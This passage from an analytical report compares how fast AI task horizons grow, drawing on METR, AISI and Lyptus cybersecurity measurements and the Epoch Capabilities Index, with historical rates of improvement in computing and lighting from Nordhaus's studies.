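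The programming benchmark shows a distortion in the other direction. Models' success falls much more steeply with task length there than on METR's own tasks. METR calculates that the slopes would match only if hard problems took people 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times, and considers this unlikely. A doubling of human time therefore seems to add more difficulty in competitive programming than in METR's tasks, so horizons in the two fields would grow at different rates even if the models improved equally in both.

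The horizon isn't a meaningful measure for questions about videos, because the number of steps needed to answer a question hardly depends on the video's length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so METR excluded video from its main analysis.

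The measure comes closest to a physical one in driving, where two hours really are twice one hour. METR took the average distance between interventions by the driver, converted it to time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied by ln 2 to get the 50% horizon. But the data come from Tesla owners, who may switch the system on only where they trust it. The data also cover only Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. The rate of 0.42 may therefore miss much of the field's progress.

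Selection probably pushes the other rates up, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire. METR also points out that the most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of these tests.

### Cybersecurity

Two groups have measured horizons for hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On each task, a model may use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

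In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months (k = 1.04). By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months (k = 1.77), at an 80% success rate. Leaving out any one model changes that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, but the tests could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, few people have attempted them, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

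AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for the best models since September 2024, excluding Mythos Preview, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is evidence against the lasting slowdown in the growth of 80% horizons that the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 had seemed to show.

The other estimate comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that applied METR's method with the help of ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

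| Field and period | Measured by | Source of human times | Doubling time | k (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME mathematics contest | METR | Assumptions based on the exam's time limit | About 3 months | 2.8 |
| Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | AISI | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 4.7 months | 1.77 |
| Cybersecurity, since 2024 | Lyptus Research | Work with ten security experts | 5.7 months | 1.46 |
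| Cybersecurity, since 2019 | Lyptus Research | Work with ten security experts | 9.8 months | 0.85 |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | METR | Distance driven, at assumed speeds | About 20 months | 0.42 |

The cybersecurity results are the best outside support for METR's recent rate, because other organizations chose the tasks and obtained the human times. They support the long-run rate less well. Hacking horizons have grown at 0.85 a year since 2019, compared with 1.19 for METR's tasks. The hacking rate is close to the rate at which DNA sequencing became cheaper, so the narrow long-run lead of task horizons over sequencing depends on which tasks are tested. Every row in the table uses human time, so none can show whether twice the time means twice the performance.

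### A capability scale without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates models by their benchmark scores and needs no data on how long people take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark covers a long period, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones score close to 100% on easy tests. Ho and colleagues therefore place each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D on one scale and predict scores with the formula

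score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's method, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73%, which puts Y one unit ahead. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is one unit ahead of Y and two ahead of X. In practice, Ho and colleagues estimate every C, D and α together by least squares.

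The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add ten to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. Ho and colleagues set both by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. A model with a capability of 0 can therefore still get half of WinoGrande right, and weaker models have negative capabilities. For the published index, Epoch AI chose more convenient numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

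The index has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index, but 35% or 46% more on the original scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of zero would also change the time a score takes to double. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because if one model gains twice as many points as another, it does so on both scales.

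### From points to doublings

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This growth was roughly linear, while METR's horizons grew exponentially, but the two are compatible. When Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with METR's horizons for the same models, they found the relation

ln h = 3.69C − 4.58,

with h in minutes. They fitted it to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. If C rises by 0.55 every year, ln h rises by

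3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03.

The horizon then grows exponentially with a k of 2.03 and doubles about every four months. Each equal step in capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

The index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the pace since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or a k of 1.94, and 6 points a year would be 1.2 doublings, or a k of 0.83.

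The figure of 1.94 almost exactly matches METR's rate for models since 2023, but the match is not independent confirmation, because the exchange rate between index points and doublings comes from METR's own horizons. A different scale for the horizon would change both figures together. If METR had reported the square root of each horizon, 5 points would correspond to half a doubling, and the index would give a k of 0.97, which would again match METR's rate almost exactly.

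We can also calculate a rate from the index without METR's data by using the odds of a correct answer, which are proportional to exp(αC). On a benchmark with an α of 1, such as WinoGrande, progress of 0.55 units a year means the odds grow with a k of 0.55, which is slower than DNA sequencing and optical data transmission. On a benchmark with an α of 3.69, k would be 2.03, the same as for the horizon. There is no basis in the index for preferring one benchmark over the other, so this method can't determine AI's rank.

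The index does provide good evidence about the shape of the trend. It is estimated without reference to dates or human completion times, and it has risen steadily, as one would expect if the horizon's exponential growth were more than a peculiarity of METR's tasks. Both measures also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April and that of METR's horizon by 40% in October. If each doubling of the horizon always corresponded to the same number of index points, the two percentages should have been the same. Either that relationship is not constant or the data are too noisy to measure the change well.

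In a later analysis by Epoch AI, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon. The exception was WeirdML, a set of programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for such restricted conditions, which might explain the difference. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily fail to show up in its data.

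Epoch AI publishes separate indices of AI capability in mathematics and software, but they cannot show whether capability has grown faster in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method forces both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Computers measured against clerks

Human work has served as a baseline for machines before. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 computing devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, with a person calculating by hand. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk with an adding machine finished a column of figures in a sixth of the time he needed by hand.

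No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines built before about 1944, he mainly used the time they took to add two numbers. For machines from the next three decades, he used a formula that also includes memory and the speed of input and output, and for later machines he used standard sets of programs. He connected these tests using ratings of common reference machines. One such machine, the VAX 11-780, was about 150 million times as powerful as a person calculating by hand.

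A long chain of tests could end up measuring something different from what it began with. To check for this, Nordhaus had a computer with a 1.7-gigahertz processor perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and compared its speed directly with hand calculation. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by the direct comparison and 410 billion times by the chain of tests. Over 150 years, this difference changes k by only about 0.001.

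From 1850 to 2006, the computing power a dollar buys grew at a k of 0.19. Nordhaus generally reports continuous rates, which are directly comparable with k. Almost all of the progress came after 1945, and Nordhaus considered the gains since then far larger than those for any other good or service in the historical record. The fastest decade was 1985 to 1995, with a k of 0.74. METR's long-run k of 1.19 for AI task horizons is 1.6 times that rate.

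Nordhaus's rates do not depend on which person he used as the baseline. He estimates that a champion using an abacus in a 1946 Tokyo contest added numbers about 4.5 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. Using the champion as the baseline would divide every machine's power by about 4.5 and leave k the same. But changing the people whom METR times can change k.

Different tests still gave somewhat different rates. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew at 0.62 a year by Nordhaus's index and at 0.52 a year by WorldBench, a test based on personal computers. The first rate is about a fifth higher than the second, a much smaller gap than those between AI fields.

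### Light priced in hours of work

For lighting, Nordhaus used human working time to measure how expensive light was, rather than as a reference speed. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kilograms of wood, and later the oil in a Roman lamp, while recording the brightness with a light meter. This gave him the output in lumen-hours, a physical unit of light. He then calculated how long people in each period had to work to get 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

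Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) republishes the series, which begins in 100,000 BCE and ends in 1992. Human Progress, a website about long-term trends, gives some of its values. The work required fell from 58 hours in prehistoric times to 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours in 1992. The rate of improvement was therefore

ln(5.4 / 0.22) / 100 = 0.03

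in the nineteenth century and

ln(0.22 / 0.00012) / 92 = 0.08

between 1900 and 1992. The second rate owes something to its end date. According to the BBC, a week's work in 1990 bought ten years of continuous light, and compact fluorescent bulbs raised this more than fivefold within a couple of years. Ending the series in 1990 lowers the rate to about 0.07.

Light thus became cheaper more slowly than solar modules, even when its price is measured in hours of work. Using that unit does not by itself produce a high rate, but it does add the growth of wages, since a worker who earns more needs less time to buy the same light. In Nordhaus's data for 1850 to 2006, computing power per dollar grew at 0.191 a year and computing power per hour's wages grew at 0.206, so rising wages contributed about 0.015. Such a small difference would not affect AI's place in the ranking.

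### Whether agent tasks could have a physical unit

METR has no unit for its tasks like those Nordhaus used. He could convert human work into physical units because each unit of output was the same whoever or whatever produced it. An addition is the same whether a clerk or a computer performs it, and a light meter can measure the light from either a fire or a bulb.

Some of agents' work comes in countable units, such as pages translated or invoices processed. For that work, one could follow the computing study and compare how many units an agent and a person complete in an hour. But counting works for tasks that can be divided into independent pieces, and METR deliberately excludes those tasks. Speed and horizon are also different measures. The adding machine of 1909 was six times as fast as a clerk, but the clerk could already add a column of any length, so a horizon measured on addition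 would have missed most of the improvement.

A few longer tasks have results that can be measured physically, such as the distance a car drives between interventions or the running time of a program that an agent was asked to speed up. Comparing these results over several generations of agents would give rates in the same kind of unit as those of other technologies. The only such series in this report so far is Tesla's, which is a poor guide to other fields because it covers a single company's product in a field that has improved unusually slowly.

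The price of having an agent complete one fixed task, measured each year, is the closest counterpart to the price of sequencing a genome. It could also be stated in hours' wages, like Nordhaus's price of light. But the series could begin only once an agent could do the task. Nordhaus had the same problem with computers, because the standard tests of the early 2000s included particle physics simulations that no 1960s machine could practically have run. He concluded that an index based on modern tasks would have shown even faster progress than his own. The task horizon measures this growth in what is feasible, which the price of a fixed task leaves out.
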